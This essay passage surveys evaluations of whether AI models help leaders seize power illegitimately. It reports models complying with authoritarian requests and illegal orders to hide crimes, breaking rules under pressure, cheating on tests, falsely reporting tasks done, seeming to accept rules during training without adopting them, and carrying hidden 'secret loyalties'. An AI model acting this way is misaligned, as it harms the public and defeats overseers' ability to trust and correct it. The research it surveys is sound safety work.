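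Other researchers have tested requests closer to a self-coup. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andy Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a system to identify protest organisers. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instead simulated a company whose chief executive gives an AI agent illegal instructions to cover up fraud and violence, with ten runs for each model. The table compares the developers whose models appear in both studies.

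| Developer | Direct authoritarian requests (Hall) | Chief executive's illegal instructions (*I must delete the evidence*) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all | Claude Sonnet 4 objected or tried to warn others |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most | Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro complied in 8 and 9 of 10 runs |
| xAI | Grok 4 complied with half | Grok 4 complied in 5 of 10 runs |
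| DeepSeek | V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent | V3.2 complied in 9 of 10 runs |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also resisted all of Hall's direct requests. Who owns the models therefore matters a great deal, because a president could choose a compliant one. Google's results suggest that a model may refuse a stranger's openly authoritarian request but follow a boss's order to hide a crime, although the model versions differed and ten runs is a small sample.

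Hall's most worrying result is that all five models almost always helped with routine maintenance of software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose. The mechanics and programmers behind a robot force would be in a similar position, because they could keep it running without ever being ordered to attack anyone. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked the scores against human judgements.

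Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic has since used the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it. Training on a test can improve a model's score without improving its behaviour elsewhere, so later results will be harder to interpret.

The largest of these tests found much less resistance. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 American and Chinese models for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. When the user wanted to take power from another party, the models refused 23.6 percent of the time on average, though some hardly ever refused. The average rate was 13.8 percent when the party losing power was an individual and rose to 41.3 percent when it was a society.

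The requests probably explain much of the difference from Hall's results. Martorell and colleagues left out illegal means, and taking power from someone can be as innocent as winning a licence that a competitor holds. The rise with scale is more informative than the average because it suggests that the models respond to something like the stakes. Even so, they helped more than half the time when a whole society would lose power.

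Military tests show a similar contrast. In an experiment described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90 percent of them. Applying the law to a situation is harder. Across the 136 military scenarios in *WARBENCH* (2026), legal compliance ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. A model's refusal rate did not predict how lawful its other answers were. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested 21 models against American military law and ethics rules, also found systematic failures.

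The small model's poor result matters for robots because a robot that has to work without a reliable connection needs a model small enough to run on board, and such a model may be among the worst at recognising an unlawful order. The leader of a self-coup is also unlikely to describe his orders as unlawful. Yoon's side, for example, has said that the troops went to the Assembly to keep order.

### Refusals that would help the president

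A model can often refuse political requests without being a safeguard against a self-coup. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests set in different countries. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

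Organising gave the lawmakers in Seoul more time. If protesters had depended on a model like this to tell people where to gather, its refusals would have helped Yoon. The experiment cannot show whether Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because the models also differ in their training data and design.

*Blind Refusal* (Philosophy of Computing, 2026) found that language models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In a comment on Hall's test, it calls the models "overly deferential to authority" because they tend to carry out authoritarian instructions and decline to help people resist them. An automated system with both tendencies could be more useful to a president than a soldier who only followed orders.

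### Machines that depart from their instructions

The full-replacement scenario depends on machines doing exactly what their owner wants. Software agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, do not always do so. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the testing organisation METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks at a higher rate than other models in 2026. Cheating here means passing a test by a method the testers did not allow.

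Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as company purchasing assistants. Financial incentives, managers' demands and pressure from employees each led to many breaches of the regulations in the models' instructions. Stating the penalty for a violation could lead to more breaches, because it turned a legal duty into a calculation of costs and benefits. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covers cases where an agent breaks a rule to meet a performance target, although nobody asked it to break the rule.

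These failures could help or harm a president. An agent that ignores the law to please a manager might also ignore it to please a president. But an agent that takes shortcuts might report that a building is secure without securing it, which would have the same effect as deliberate delay by soldiers, even though nobody intended it. A commander can at least guess why a colonel is late, whereas a president might not find out that the system had failed until lawmakers had voted.

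### Proposals for machines that refuse

In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design "law-following" AI agents, which would refuse to break a broad set of laws even when their users ordered them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey their principal and break the law whenever doing so served the principal's interests. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents without treating them as persons with rights.

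*The Law-Following AI Framework* finds the high refusal rates in the laws-of-war experiment encouraging, but warns that developers would have to test whether the behaviour lasts when a model's situation or goals change. A model might also appear to accept a rule during training without adopting it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent, which are hard to apply to a machine, and that some actions that are harmless when one person takes them could do great damage when AI systems take them quickly or in large numbers.

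*Claude's constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published rules for its general-access models, deals with power more directly. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is close to Forethought's. The tests of legitimacy are whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether the action is open or secret. Closing an elected legislature by surprise would fail at least the first two. But the rules do not fully cover models Anthropic builds for specialised uses, which might include a military model.

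Forethought wants similar refusals in military AI, and divided control. It is also concerned about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that a developer builds into a system to make it serve one person. A written rule against helping with coups would not reveal these, so Forethought calls for outside checks of the system itself. Those checks would need inspectors whom the president could not dismiss at will.

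### Would a refusing weapon weaken human control?

Armed forces could object to such rules because a weapon that can refuse an order has to interpret it, and may do so wrongly in the middle of a battle. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that when language-model agents interpret the rules for using force, authority shifts from people to the model, and people can no longer easily see how it reached its conclusion. The paper is about agents that act, but its reasoning also applies to agents that decline to act.

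This concern became a public dispute in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He said current AI was not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Hall quotes the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as calling Anthropic's position an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order.

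The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. Hegseth's objection has some force, since nobody elected Amodei and a company with the power to forbid uses could also block good ones. But a government's promise to stay within the law offers little protection against a self-coup, because the president claims that the law is on his side, as Yoon did on 3 December. If a country buys its AI abroad and the foreign company can refuse a use, the president would also have to get that company's consent or replace its AI.

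Anthropic's limits applied before anyone used the model, whereas the proposed machines would refuse orders as they arrive. Supporters of refusal can answer part of the military's objection by keeping the refusal passive, because a machine that declines to act, rather than fighting back, leaves people free to do the job themselves. In its rules, Anthropic asks Claude to object openly and passively, and forbids it to sabotage or deceive the people overseeing it.

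It would also be difficult to make the refusals narrow enough. A rule against using force around a parliament would have protected the Assembly in Seoul, but it would also have stopped Lula's government from removing rioters from Brazil's Congress. The machine would have to distinguish an attack on the institution from an effort to defend it.

### Soldiers who judge their orders

In *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, Parsons (2025) uses Yoon's declaration of martial law to argue that soldiers must sometimes disobey an elected president. He accepts that ordinary soldiers could not have known that night whether the declaration was lawful. He thinks they still had a duty to refuse, because Yoon was using the army against his political opponents, and a politically neutral army cannot take part in that.

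If Parsons is right about the law, a machine that refused only clearly illegal orders might have obeyed Yoon, at least until the vote at 01:02. But he may be underestimating the soldiers. The legal officers who objected to the raid on the election commission recognised the problem within hours. A system with their legal knowledge might have detected it too, if it also had information about the troops' real purpose.

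Parsons's critics, Kori Schake and Jason Smith, worry that an army which decides when to obey may come to see itself as the guardian of the constitution. Just Security raises a similar concern about its own findings: officers who feel free to resist a torture order may also feel free to act on their own view of whether an election was legitimate. Brazil's protesters camped outside army headquarters because they hoped officers would do this. Parsons replies that soldiers should refuse passively, accept punishment and never try to take power. His rule would have allowed Freire Gomes to reject Bolsonaro's decree, but would not obviously have allowed Guatemala's army to remove Serrano.

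South Korea's government wants to write a limited right of refusal into law. Article 25 of the law on military service says that soldiers must obey their superiors' official orders. Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, describes how the proposal has changed. In November 2025, the defence ministry suggested that soldiers could refuse clearly illegal orders without suffering for it. By February 2026, after opposition lawmakers had warned that soldiers might abuse the right and disrupt the chain of command, a revised version provided only for raising objections. In June, the ministry said it was considering a procedure in which a soldier would first object, someone would assess the order, and the soldier could then refuse it in specified cases, such as when it was connected with an illegal martial law.

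This is weaker than a plain right to refuse, but it could still obstruct a self-coup that depends on speed. If several officers had formally objected at 23:00 on 3 December, a two-hour review would have delayed the operation to within minutes of the vote. The procedure would protect officers who now have to invent excuses for moving slowly. It would protect much less against a president who could wait weeks for an answer or choose who reviews the objections.

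### From written answers to armed robots

Written tests measure how often a language model refuses in text. The robots and drones in the field record were mostly under remote control, and their onboard software detected movement or followed a target without assessing whether an order was lawful, so it could not refuse one. Where a language model does plan a robot's actions, it may pass instructions to separate software that steers and aims, and an operator may be able to take over manually if the model refuses. The written tests don't measure how often operators would do so.

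The tests also use imaginary situations, and most score a single answer. Martorell and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and did not test what a persistent user could get the models to do. A security force would give a system hours of instructions, camera images and reports, some of them false. If those reports described the lawmakers as armed intruders, a model that reliably refused to attack a parliament might not recognise that it was attacking one.

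A government could also change the model. Hall points out that his test cannot measure what someone with special access, inside a government or an AI company, could make a model do. A president with his own robot force would have that access, and could replace any system that refused during trials. Yoon could not screen his colonels this way, because he learned which of them would stall only after he had given the order.
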